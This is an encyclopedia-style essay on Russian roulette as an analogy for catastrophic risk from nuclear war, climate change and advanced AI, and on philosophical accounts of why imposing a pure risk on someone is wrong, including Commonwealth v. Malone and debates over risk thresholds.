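# Russian Roulette Analogies for Catastrophic Risk

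## What is the Russian roulette comparison, and what is it used to argue?

Russian roulette is a game in which a player puts one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, holds the muzzle to their head and pulls the trigger. If the spin is fair, the player has a one-in-six chance of dying, or about 16.7%. Since at least the 1980s, people who warn of large disasters have said that a government, an industry or humanity as a whole is playing Russian roulette with everyone's life. They have made this comparison about nuclear deterrence, greenhouse gas emissions and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

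People use the comparison to convey the probability of a catastrophe and to make a moral argument. Spinning the cylinder and firing at a stranger is wrong, and hardly anyone would change their mind on learning that the chamber was empty. The argument is that a project that exposes everyone to a similar chance of death without asking them is wrong for the same reason, even if everyone survives.

### The game and the people in it

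A single pull carries a one in six risk of death. A player who spins the cylinder before each pull survives *n* pulls with probability (5/6)ⁿ, which is about 48% for four pulls and 16% for ten.

The moral question depends on who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it. A man who plays alone may be foolish, and he may wrong a family that depends on him, but he risks only his own life. Friends who each agree to take a turn have all accepted the danger. An imposed catastrophe resembles only a third case, in which someone points the revolver at a person who has not agreed. Most of the people a nuclear war would kill, for example, never agreed to the risk.

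In the philosophy of risk, shooting at an unwilling person is a *risk imposition*, an act that gives another person a chance of harm they would not otherwise have faced. The shooter lacks the target's *informed consent*, meaning agreement given freely by someone who understands the risk and is able to refuse it. The comparison is still imperfect, because the shooter is safe himself, whereas anyone who brought about human extinction would die with everyone else. Sharing the danger may show that a person sincerely expects some good to come of taking the risk, but it doesn't mean that anyone else has agreed to it.

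A gamble can also look different before and after its outcome is known. Judged *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before the trigger is pulled, the stranger faces a one-in-six chance of death. Judged *ex post*, by who actually gains and loses, five shots in six leave nobody wounded. The British cosmologist Martin Rees relied on this difference when he wrote about the Cold War in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012). He granted that nuclear deterrence had, in a sense, worked, but he did not think this made it a wise policy, since a player with one or two bullets in the gun is also more likely to live than to die.

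### The argument in steps

Written out, the moral argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Firing a one-bullet revolver at a person who has not agreed to it is wrong, even if the chamber turns out to be empty.
2. A given project (keeping nuclear arsenals on alert, say, or building a machine far more intelligent than people) exposes everyone to a comparable chance of death without their agreement.
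3. No morally relevant difference separates the project from the shot.
4. Therefore the project is wrong, even if everyone survives it.

Premise 1 seems true, but it is hard to explain why the act is wrong if the stranger is unhurt and never learns of the gun. Any explanation must also allow driving and flying to be permissible, even though they put bystanders at a small risk of death without their permission.

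Premise 2 combines a claim about probability with a claim about consent. The probability is open to doubt because nobody can work out the odds of an unprecedented disaster the way they can by counting a revolver's chambers. It is also unclear what would count as consent from the eight billion people at risk, and whether a vote, or the agreement people would give under fair conditions, could replace asking each of them.

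Most of the dispute concerns premise 3. The shot does the stranger no good, but the builders of a new technology promise cures and wealth, which raises the question of how large a benefit could make up for a one-in-six chance of death. Unlike the stranger before the gun came out, humanity is already in danger, so the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects the comparison and likens advanced AI to risky surgery. The death of everyone may also differ in kind from the death of one person. Even someone who accepts the conclusion still has to work out who has done wrong, because a project with thousands of contributors has no one person who imposes the risk.

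The word "comparable" in premise 2 is vague. Firing a revolver with one bullet in 600 chambers at a stranger still seems wrong, so the argument does not need a risk as high as one in six. But the smaller the risk needed to make the shot wrong, the harder it is to justify ordinary driving. "Wrong" is also ambiguous, since it can mean wrong in all circumstances or wrong unless there is a weighty reason to act. Rees considered the alternative in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and he still would not have accepted even a one-in-six chance of a war that killed hundreds of millions if the alternative had been a certain Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Another person might accept every premise in the weaker sense of "wrong" and think that avoiding the invasion was a weighty enough reason to take the risk.

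### The game as a measure of danger

Many people use the comparison mainly to convey how large a risk is. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who helped invent public-key cryptography, used it this way for nuclear war. His chapter, *Nuclear War*, is in *Breakthrough*, a book he edited with the Moscow professor Anatoly Gromyko that appeared in Russian and English in 1987, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The chapter starts with a coin-tossing game in which a player who guesses wrong dies. This is equivalent to Russian roulette with a two-chambered revolver, and the chance of surviving thirty rounds is about one in a billion. With six chambers, the player can expect to live three times as long, and with 600 chambers, a hundred times as long as with six. But someone who pulled the trigger of the 600-chambered gun once a day would still have a 5% chance of dying in the first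 month, and would die eventually.

Hellman compared the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to pulling the trigger of a revolver with two or three chambers, because President Kennedy had put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even. He compared smaller wars, false alarms and missiles that strayed off course to pulling the trigger of a gun with many more chambers. He concluded that a nuclear war was virtually inevitable within a century unless the superpowers changed their behavior.

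Repeated pulls of the trigger make death certain if the risk per pull stays above some fixed positive level, as it does with a revolver. Death is also certain if the risk falls too slowly. For example, a player who faces one chance in two of dying, then one in three, then one in four and so on will still die eventually. Surviving for ever is possible only if the risks shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If the risk is one in six in the first decade and halves in every decade after that, the chance of surviving for ever is about 70%. Hellman's conclusion therefore holds, as he intended, for a world that doesn't change its behaviour, but a world that reduced the risk fast enough could also survive without ever eliminating it.

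In later work, Hellman converted yearly risks into games of Russian roulette. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, estimated that the risk of a major nuclear war before Russia's invasion of Ukraine was roughly 1% a year, and equated this with one worldwide game about every fifteen years. (The conversion is loose, since 1% a year adds up to 14% over fifteen years and takes about eighteen to reach one in six.) He thought the world was playing about once a year while the war in Ukraine lasted. In *Rethinking National Security*, Hellman assumed a risk of only one in 500 a year over the eighty-year life of a newborn child. The total is just under 15%, which is close enough to the odds of the game that he asked whether Americans were playing it with their next generation.

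Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made one in six the best-known figure in the field. His book *The Precipice* (2020) is about *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In an interview about the book, Ord estimated the chance that humanity does not get through the next hundred years at about one in six, based on his own judgement of the separate dangers. *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (Lofthouse, 2020) compared this estimate with the odds of the revolver. Rees had given odds of one in two in a 2003 book, but Ord explained that Rees had counted any collapse of civilisation, including one from which people might recover.

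Ord argues that humanity is being imprudent. He compared it to an adolescent who risks a whole future for the sake of the next ten minutes. In this comparison the player is also the victim, so the risk is alarming even if nobody has wronged anyone else.

United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres (2024) used the phrase more loosely, to convey recklessness. In his *Special address on climate action*, given at the American Museum of Natural History in June 2024, he said that "we are playing Russian roulette with our planet". He had just cited an 80% chance that at least one of the next five years would be more than 1.5 degrees Celsius warmer than the pre-industrial average. Those odds are far worse than the game's, but they are the odds of crossing a temperature limit, and Ord gave climate change only a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Warming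 also does its damage gradually, while a revolver either fires or does not.

Guterres said "we" in that speech, but the rest of it suggests that the people holding the gun are not always the people it is pointed at. He said that the richest 1% of people emit as much as two-thirds of humanity, that the people least responsible suffer most, and that the fossil fuel industry had obstructed progress for decades.

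### The game as an accusation

A speaker who accuses someone of playing Russian roulette has to divide humanity in this way. The writer Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made the accusation against AI companies in a 2023 essay for *Nautilus* magazine. They argue that nobody can control an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Control would require people to explain the system's choices, predict them and check the predictions, and people could do none of this reliably. In their view, even a "safer AI" would mean roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber". They called for a pause and argued that companies such as OpenAI bear the burden of proving their products safe.

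With a nearly full cylinder, the comparison adds little, since an act that will probably kill everyone is wrong under almost any moral theory. The case then depends on the claim that most chambers are loaded, which the argument from control does not quite establish. If nobody can verify that a system is safe, the number of bullets is unknown, but not necessarily high. Hunt and Yampolskiy also argue that it is high because stronger groups and species have generally crushed or subjugated weaker ones, but this is evidence by analogy and much weaker than the proof of impossibility they claim for the rest of their argument.

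Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, has made the accusation more than once, though not always against the same people. In a December 2025 episode of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, summarised in Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), he accused the heads of the AI companies. TeamDay's *Stuart Russell* reports that he cited estimates of extinction risk from the industry's own leaders, 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 30% from Elon Musk, and said that they were playing with every human being "without our permission".

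Two months later, at a summit in New Delhi, Russell told AFP that it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on earth (*AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher*, NDTV, 2026). The companies still hold the gun in this version, but Russell believes that each of their chief executives would like to "disarm" and cannot do so alone, because investors would dismiss them. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) adds that competitors would take their place. If Russell is right, only governments can take the gun away, which is why he blames them.

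Russell also limits the charge to future machines, stressing in *Doomsday tech*, a September 2026 AFP report in Prothom Alo, that fears of extinction do not concern current systems. The same report covers Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, of "gambling with our lives", and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

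Their belief matters to the accusation even if it is poor evidence about the odds. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific", and he may be right. But a man who fires a gun he thinks may be loaded cannot excuse himself by saying that nobody checked the cylinder.

### Baum's great downside dilemma

Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, uses the game to model choices that might be justified. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, begins by asking whether the reader would play for a million dollars. He guesses that most readers would refuse. He then imagines a player who is broke and has a chronic illness he cannot afford to cure. Because this player has less to lose and more to gain, Baum thinks playing might be reasonable.

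A *great downside dilemma* has the same structure, with civilisation in the player's place. Civilisation must choose whether to take a risk that will greatly improve the human condition if it works out, but may destroy civilisation if it doesn't. Baum identifies two past cases. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They thought the chance was exceptionally small, wrote that further work was highly desirable, and went ahead. In 1974, astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope to send a message towards a star cluster 25,000 light years away, without knowing whether anyone who received it would be friendly.

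Baum's clearest future case is stratospheric geoengineering, which would inject particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight and cool the planet. The particles fall out within five or ten years, so someone must keep replacing them. If a war or a pandemic interrupted this work, temperatures would quickly rise again and harm an already weakened population, possibly causing human extinction. Baum gives no final verdict, but he suggests that civilisation might do best to endure ordinary global warming, however painful, if it could survive that but not the sudden rebound.

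Baum's discussion of artificial general intelligence (AI that is capable across a wide range of domains) shows why the *baseline* matters. The baseline is what would happen if nobody did the risky act, including the dangers people would still face. In his hypothetical example, launching such a system has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but without it humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from other causes. The launch lowers the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, so it is not obvious that it counts as a risk imposition, which has to give people a chance of harm they would not otherwise have faced. Anthropic also appeals to a baseline when it defends staying in the AI race. According to AFP, it argues that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone.

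Baum draws a practical lesson from the desperate player: people can make a dangerous technology less tempting by improving the circumstances that would drive them to it, for example by cutting emissions or relieving poverty. This lesson holds no matter who makes the choice. The justification for the gamble itself is harder to apply to civilisation, because Baum's sick man risks his own life and collects the prize himself. In 1945, a small group of physicists and officials took the chance, and everyone else bore it without knowing. Rees complained in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the Cold War had "dragooned" people into such a gamble, and he wondered what odds most European citizens would have accepted if asked for their informed consent. Baum's dilemma leaves that question out, since it treats the people who choose and the people who might die as one player.

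## Why is it wrong to play Russian roulette on someone who is never hurt?

While a woman sleeps, her housemate puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at her head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty. He never does anything like it again, and she never finds out. The case derives from "Imposing Risks", a 1986 essay by the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, and philosophers who write about risk now test their theories on it. They call it a *pure risk imposition* because the harm never happens and the person exposed never learns of the risk or suffers from it.

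Almost everyone thinks the housemate did something seriously wrong. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, lists several signs that he violated his victim's rights and did not merely behave badly. No amount of pleasure, his own or anyone else's, could justify what he did. The victim or a bystander could justifiably have used even extreme force to stop him. If he has no good reason or excuse, the state could fairly punish him. But it is hard to say what he did to the sleeping woman, who wakes up no worse off than if he had stayed out of her room. People who condemn a gamble with humanity's survival face the same difficulty if humanity survives.

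*'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen 2022), an article in the journal *Law and Philosophy*, argues that the victim's fear and its effects cannot be what makes the shot wrong. If her housemate confesses in the morning, she may put a lock on her door, sleep at friends' houses or move out. The article accepts that these are real harms, but they follow from the shot only if she hears about it, and the shot is no better if she doesn't. Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), a review of work by the legal philosopher John Oberdiek, draws the same conclusion about emotional distress.

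### Is a risk itself a harm?

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in a 2003 article that being put at risk is a harm in its own right. As Bowen presents it, her account rests on people's desires. Most people want not to be in danger. If a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants, then the shooter makes the sleeper's life worse by endangering her, even if she never notices.

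This would be convenient, as Bowen points out, because law and morality already have rules for dealing with harm. Many people think the state may restrict conduct that harms others, that a right is stronger when violating it would do more harm, and that force in self-defence must be proportionate to the harm it prevents. If risk is a harm, all of these rules apply to the sleeping woman without any new principle, but some may not apply if it isn't. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, concluded that if liability requires harm, imposing a risk in the sense of a statistical frequency should be neither a tort nor a crime.

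The obvious objection is that a risk that never results in injury leaves the sleeper no worse off. Bowen adopts a standard definition, on which an event harms a person only if it makes her life go worse than it would have otherwise. According to Placani's *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (2017), the legal philosopher Stephen Perry thinks that a risk might be a wrong but cannot be a harm.

Finkelstein can reply that a frustrated desire makes the sleeper worse off, but her critics ask which desires count. Perry objects that if people's actual desires count, the shooter would not harm someone who happened not to mind, since people can prefer almost anything. Oberdiek objects that if the desires that count are those people would have if they knew all the facts, the risk disappears, because the sleeper would know that the chamber was empty and would have nothing to object to. Bowen thinks Finkelstein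 can answer Perry, because anyone who ties well-being to desires already accepts that what harms one person may not harm another. Bowen thinks she can also answer Oberdiek, because a well-informed person could know everything about the gun before the shot without knowing which chamber would come up.

Bowen's own objection is that the sleeper wants to be out of danger only because she doesn't want to be shot. He borrows the example of a man who hopes for snow in the mountains so that he can ski. If it snows but he never goes, the snow does him no good, even though he got what he hoped for. In the same way, if the sleeper is not shot, she loses nothing when the shooter frustrates her wish to be out of danger. Bowen concedes that risk might harm anyone who wants safety for its own sake. But shooting at the sleeper is no less wrong if she doesn't want safety in that way, so this harm cannot be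 what makes it wrong.

Bowen also raises a problem about adding up harms. Suppose someone exposes one person to a 50% chance of an electric shock and another to a 25% chance of the same shock. If the shock does 100 units of harm, a crude measure would put the harm of the risk at 50 units for the first person and 25 for the second. If both then receive the shock, their totals are 150 and 125, although they have the same injuries. Finkelstein replies that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so each total is 100. But then the shock makes the first person worse off by 50 and the second by 75, which is odd for identical shocks. Her defenders could accept this by arguing that a person already harmed has less left to lose. They would still have to explain why the harm of being at risk disappears when the injury occurs, and Bowen doubts that they can.

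The shooter may still have done something wrong. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe distinguishes wronging someone from harming them, using the case of a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian who never notices the car. On several plausible accounts, the driver wrongs the pedestrian, whether or not she also harms him.

### A right not to be put at risk

The philosopher David McCarthy defends the *Risk Thesis*, the claim that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. On this view, the shooter infringed the sleeper's right when he pulled the trigger, whether or not the chamber was loaded. This is the most direct explanation of the case, because it does not require showing that the sleeper was injured, and it fits all of Smith's signs of a violated right.

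McCarthy thinks that the right covers every risk, however small. Smith retells an example that shows why. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond he shares with his neighbour, the neighbour has a one-in-1,000 chance of being exposed to a harmful dose. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one person receives a harmful dose is nearly two in three. If the right covered only large risks, using the pond might infringe it and using the river might not, which would make the river the better choice. On McCarthy's view, using the river infringes a million rights, so the man cannot excuse the risk by spreading it over many people.

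A right not to be exposed to any risk seems to forbid ordinary activities such as making toast, which could start a fire that kills a neighbour. McCarthy replies that a strong enough reason can make it permissible to infringe a right. For example, a man who will die without a certain drug may take it from someone else's large supply if he has no time to ask. Someone who plays Russian roulette on another person has no reason of that kind.

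The Risk Thesis does not explain why the sleeper has a right against the shot, and saying that she has one comes close to repeating that the shot wrongs her. Bowen mentions one simple possibility, that people's duties depend on the evidence available when they act. On the evidence the shooter had, the shot had a one-in-six chance of killing her, and he had nothing to gain by it. On this view, what he discovered afterwards about the chamber is irrelevant.

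Bowen prefers to explain the right by how easily things could have gone wrong. He quotes the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who compares a ball at the bottom of a hole with a ball balanced on the tip of a cone. Neither has moved, but a breath of wind would knock the second one off. Bowen suggests that people have a right to be safe in the way the ball in the hole is safe. Others must not harm them or act in a way that could easily have harmed them. A slightly harder spin might have put the bullet under the hammer and killed the sleeper. On this view, pulling the trigger wronged her because it nearly harmed her, even though the risk itself did her no harm.

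The proposal is only a sketch, and it doesn't settle how much the odds matter. Bowen's condition requires only one nearby possibility in which the sleeper is shot. A revolver with 600 chambers seems to meet this condition just as one with six does, since a small change in the spin could bring up the bullet in either. That fits the judgement that firing either gun at her is wrong, but something else would have to explain why firing the six-chamber gun is worse.

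### The loss of safe options

Oberdiek (2012) argued in *The Moral Significance of Risking* that imposing a risk on someone needs justification because it limits that person's autonomy. He followed the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that people can lead autonomous lives only if they have an adequate range of worthwhile options. Someone who sets a trap on a path removes the option of walking there safely, even if nobody ever steps on it. In another of Oberdiek's examples, quoted by Placani, a bullet flies just past a man who doesn't know that anyone has fired at him. A step to the left would have killed him, so for that moment he was not free to move safely.

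If someone objects that the sleeping woman lost no option she would have used, Oberdiek can reply that a lost option matters even if the person never misses it. Bowen describes a woman who chooses between two doors, not knowing that someone has locked one of them. She picks the open door and gets what she wanted, but on Raz's view she did not have an adequate choice. Some philosophers disagree because they think autonomy depends only on how a person reaches her decision. Even if Raz is right, the sleeper's case is different because she isn't choosing anything. The shot could have ended all her future choices, but she wakes up with every one of them. Oberdiek still has to explain why risking her autonomy, as the shooter did, amounts to reducing it.

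The account also leaves out some possible victims. Placani imagines a gunman who fires at a person in a coma, and Bowen considers babies and people in the later stages of Alzheimer's disease. None of them has the kind of options Raz had in mind, but playing roulette on them is obviously wrong. Placani adds that the account misdescribes even an awake victim's complaint. A person who survives an attempted murder objects mainly that someone tried to kill her, not that she could not have stepped safely to the left.

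Oberdiek's explanation works better for lasting dangers than for a single round of Russian roulette. A minefield closes off land that people would otherwise farm or cross, even if no mine ever explodes. One round played on a sleeping person closes off very little.

### At the shooter's mercy

Oberdiek also wrote that a person who imposes a risk claims authority over someone else's life. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) develop this idea using the republican theory of freedom from political philosophy. On this theory, a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with her choices at will and with impunity. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. Even if the master never interferes, the slave is unfree because the master could change his mind at any time. Philip Pettit, whose version of the theory Maheshwari and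 Nyholm follow, calls this condition *domination*.

The shooter alone decides whether the sleeping woman will face death, and she cannot refuse or escape. She is at his mercy whether or not the chamber is loaded, so the domination account deals well with pure risk, where no harm results. The account doesn't require a long-standing inequality between them. Maheshwari and Nyholm think that two drunk drivers on the same road dominate each other, since each takes the other's life into his hands.

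They developed the account with real disputes in mind. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing there and slashed their tyres. One mother, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit, complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test". In 2020, cleaners in San Francisco complained that contractors had sent them into Amazon offices without telling them that people infected with the coronavirus had used the space. In both places, the people at risk objected partly to the danger and partly to the fact that someone else had decided they should face it.

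Babies are a difficulty for Pettit's theory too, because it concerns relations between adults. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that it does not obviously explain what is wrong with exposing a baby to danger or playing roulette on a sleeping dog. They suggest that different risks may be wrong for different reasons. This may be true in general, but it fits the roulette case poorly, because playing roulette on a sleeping adult seems wrong for much the same reason as playing it on a sleeping baby.

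It is also unclear how far domination explains the wrong. A housemate with a gun has the power to shoot the woman every night, including the nights when he doesn't fire. If his power over her is the problem, firing the gun must add something to it. Maheshwari and Nyholm can reply that he exercises the power when he fires. But he would also exercise power over her without her knowledge if he crept in and moved her slippers, and that would be a minor offence. The shot is so much worse because it could have killed her. Domination seems to be an additional wrong, separate from endangering her.

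### The shooter's attitude

The remaining explanation concerns the shooter's state of mind. He was willing to gamble with a woman's life for a moment's amusement, so perhaps the wrong is his contempt for her, and the exact risk hardly matters. If someone had replaced the bullet with a dummy without his knowledge, the gun could not have killed her, but his attitude would have been just as bad.

Placani defends a version of this view. She thinks that firing a gun at someone, even someone in a coma, shows a deep lack of respect and treats the victim as a target. She argues that this also harms the victim, because people have an interest in their dignity. But she is mainly concerned with people who create a risk because they want to cause harm, and the roulette player may not want that. He resembles a man in one of her examples, who puts obstacles on a drag race course to make the race more exciting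 and would be devastated if anyone were hurt. She allows that reckless acts can violate dignity too, but she doesn't work out which ones do.

Bowen replies to Placani that shooting at the sleeper is disrespectful because the shooter has a duty to her not to do it, so disrespect cannot be the source of that duty.

McCarthy takes up a suggestion of Thomson's and argues that roulette differs from making toast because the roulette player intends to impose a risk. Smith tests this by switching the motives. He first imagines a man with a broken toaster who is offered a slice of toast if he will play roulette on his neighbour, using a revolver picked at random from a large set in which only one is loaded. The man only wants toast and doesn't want to endanger anybody, yet playing for this reason is hardly better than playing for the thrill. Smith then imagines a man who makes toast he doesn't want,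 only to expose his neighbour to the tiny risk of a fire. The man is malicious, but the neighbour could not justifiably break his fingers to stop him, or even smash the toaster.

These cases count strongly against the view that only the agent's aims matter. They count less against blaming the shooter for being willing to endanger a life for a trivial reward. Smith himself says that such willingness is little better than a direct desire to impose the risk. But nobody can judge whether the reward was trivial without knowing the size of the risk, so this version of the explanation still has to take account of the risk.

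### Commonwealth v. Malone

In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania had to judge a roulette player's state of mind. In February 1945, James Malone, 17, was living in Lancaster with the family of his friend William Long, 13. Malone had taken a revolver from his uncle's home, and Long had found a cartridge in his father's room. At a dairy store in the evening, Malone suggested playing "Russian Poker", and Long answered, "I don't care; go ahead". Malone held the revolver against Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. The gun fired on the third pull, and Long died two days later.

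Malone testified that he had loaded the chamber just to the right of the firing chamber and had not expected the gun to go off. He said he had never meant to hurt his friend. The jury convicted him of second-degree murder, and the trial court sentenced him to five to ten years in prison. He appealed, arguing that the facts supported at most involuntary manslaughter.

The Supreme Court rejected the appeal. In Pennsylvania, first-degree murder required intent to kill, but second-degree murder required only malice. The court held that a person shows malice by deliberately doing something needless "in callous disregard of its likely harmful effects on others". It compared such an act to firing a gun into a crowd. Long's death was accidental in the sense that Malone didn't intend it, but Malone had pulled the trigger on purpose, knowing the gun was loaded. The prosecution did not need to prove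 a motive.

The court described the consequences of the three pulls as "at least sixty per cent certain". It didn't explain the figure, but the opinion describes the game as played with a five-chambered revolver, and three chambers out of five is 60%. This is correct if the bullet was equally likely to be in any chamber and Malone did not spin the cylinder between pulls. If he had spun it before each pull, the chance of a shot would have been about 49%.

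The judgment gives some support to the idea that the shooter's attitude matters, since malice is a state of mind. But Malone was convicted even though he was friendly towards Long and the jury accepted that he did not intend to kill him. The court inferred his malice from what he did and how likely it was to kill. It also did not treat Long's "go ahead" as a defence, though that does not settle whether consent can ever make such a gamble permissible.

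Because Long died, the case shows how culpable a person can be for causing a death by taking a pointless risk. It doesn't show that Malone would have wronged Long if all three chambers had been empty. In negligence law, a person who only exposes someone else to a risk owes no compensation, even if the risk was foreseeable and unreasonable. Adar and Ronen Perry challenge this rule in *Negligence Without Harm* (2022). McCarthy has suggested that the practice of compensation may reflect a basic rule that people are liable for the risks they impose. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend his suggestion against objections that Stephen Perry and Arthur Ripstein made to similar ideas. The law may therefore be a poor guide to whether the sleeping woman has a complaint, since legal scholars disagree about its underlying principle.

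### When everyone survives the gamble

Suppose a group carries out a project with a one-in-six chance of killing everyone on earth. The project succeeds, nobody dies, and most people never hear about the danger.

If Finkelstein is right that risk is a harm, the group harmed nearly everyone, except those who were glad to take the chance. By the crude measure from the electric shock example, each of eight billion people suffered a sixth of the harm of death, which adds up to the equivalent of about 1.3 billion deaths, even though nobody died. On her account, the project could be a very serious wrong, but such a large total is also a reason to doubt the measure, or that risk is a harm at all.

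According to the Risk Thesis, the group infringed eight billion rights, even though no one was hurt. But McCarthy holds that people may infringe rights for strong enough reasons. The group might have been trying to cure a disease or prevent a war, whereas the housemate had no such reason.

Oberdiek's account may fit this gamble better than it fits the sleeping woman. Most of the people at risk are awake and making plans, and the project leaves them nowhere safe to go. But a successful project might give people new options, such as a longer life, and Oberdiek would have to decide whether these make up for the temporary loss of safe ones.

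Maheshwari and Nyholm put great weight on whether anyone could have stopped the group. A secret project leaves everyone at the mercy of a few people. The domination would be less severe if those at risk could inspect the project, challenge it and shut it down, even if the odds stayed the same. Two states that threaten each other with nuclear weapons resemble the two drunk drivers in some ways, but they also endanger billions of people who threaten nobody.

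The attitude explanation might excuse the group. Scientists who hope to end a disease, and who would be horrified if anyone died, are not treating people as targets. If playing roulette on the sleeping woman were wrong only because it showed contempt, the scientists' good motives would clear them. A critic would have to argue that they cared too little about the danger or accepted too large a risk for the expected benefit.

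## If Russian roulette is wrong, why are driving and flying allowed?

Smith uses the example of a man making toast to show how far a right against risk might reach. There is a chance, perhaps one in billions, that his toaster will start a fire and kill his neighbour, and he hasn't asked her permission. If the shot at the sleeping woman was wrong because it put her at risk of death without her agreement, making toast seems wrong for the same reason.

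The philosopher Hansson (2004) draws the same conclusion about driving in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. If nobody could impose a risk without the agreement of everyone exposed to it, any resident of a town could forbid everyone else to drive there, and anyone who breathed coal smoke could forbid the neighbours to heat their houses. People would block so many of one another's activities that hardly anyone could do anything.

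The most general objection to the argument from Russian roulette is that the people who condemn a dangerous project also drive, fly and cook, so they can't consistently hold that imposing a risk on people without their consent is always wrong. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, accepts that a right against all such risks would drastically restrict people's freedom to act. But he adds that imposing risks can't be generally unobjectionable in an ethics based on rights, so the task is to work out which risks people have a right against.

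McCarthy replies that a strong enough reason can justify infringing a right, but this is hard to apply here because the man's only reason is that he wants toast. If that can outweigh a right, rights are weak, which philosophers call the "cheapening of rights" problem. Smith points out that someone could agree that a dying man may take another person's medicine and still deny that wanting toast could ever justify infringing a right. A better reply would explain why making toast doesn't infringe any right.

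### A limit on probability

The simplest explanation is that people have a right only against risks above a certain size. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed limits of concern for lethal risks are one in 100,000 and one in 1,000,000, and that proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. He notes that people do accept risks of this size, which doesn't show that they ought to.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that a theory of rights could set a probability below which imposing a risk violates no one's rights. Stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, so the theory sets no minimum harm, and it seems to have no basis for setting a minimum probability either. Hansson grants that a small chance of a great harm need not count the same as a small harm, but he knows of no way to derive the limit from the rights themselves. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article,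 adds that it is implausible to set a limit without considering what anyone gains from the risk.

Suppose the limit is one in 500,000. Smith imagines 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a single bullet. A man picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at his neighbour's head. If each revolver has six chambers, the chance of killing her is one in 600,000, so he stays within the limit. With enough revolvers, the shot could be less likely to kill her than the toast. But she could still justifiably use force to stop him, and his enjoyment would still be no excuse.

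Small risks can also add up for one person, as they can for the people downstream of the polluted river. If a thousand factories each expose a woman to an independent one-in-100,000 risk of death, her total risk is about 1%, even though each factory stays within a limit of one in 100,000.

Whether a risk exceeds the limit can depend on how someone describes it. Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, considers a man who wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls, half of them blue asbestos and half brown. If he ignores any risk below one in 15,000, he can ignore the risk of each kind, at one in 20,000, but not the risk of asbestos of either kind, at one in 10,000. Both kinds are equally dangerous, so it would be absurd if distinguishing their colours could make drilling acceptable. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against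 the de minimis principle*, conclude that a theory of how people should decide should not include a threshold for ignoring risks.

It may also be impossible to check whether a risk is below the one-in-100,000 limit. Hansson explains that epidemiologists can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if it is about 10% or more. The lifetime risk of dying from a common disease such as coronary disease is about 10%, so a substance that killed one in every hundred people exposed to it, a thousand times the limit, might escape notice.

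### Normal and abnormal harms

Smith keeps the idea that people have a right only against high risks, but he proposes a different measure of how high a risk is. Suppose the neighbour dies in a fire after the man makes toast. People would want an explanation, such as faulty wiring, a gas leak, or the man having fallen asleep. If she dies because he fired one of the 100,000 revolvers at her, nobody needs such an explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and could just as easily have been in that one as in any other.

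Smith calls an outcome abnormal if it would need a special explanation. He ranks the possible outcomes of an act by how abnormal they are, starting at zero for the most normal. The lower a harm's rank, the greater its *normic risk*, Smith's term for risk measured this way. He proposes that people have a right that others not expose them to a high normic risk of harm. The man with the revolvers violates this right, but the man with the toaster does not.

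The ranks don't combine as probabilities do. "A or B" is as abnormal as whichever of the two is less abnormal:

rank(A or B) = min{rank(A), rank(B)}

Smith uses this rule to show that adding revolvers never lowers the normic risk. Some chamber must come up, so the outcome "some chamber comes up" has rank zero. By the rule, at least one chamber has rank zero. The chambers are all equally normal, so they all have rank zero, including the one that holds the bullet. The neighbour therefore faces the greatest possible normic risk however many revolvers there are.

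The rule also applies to the river case, because if it would be fairly normal for someone downstream to be harmed, it must be fairly normal for some particular person to be harmed.

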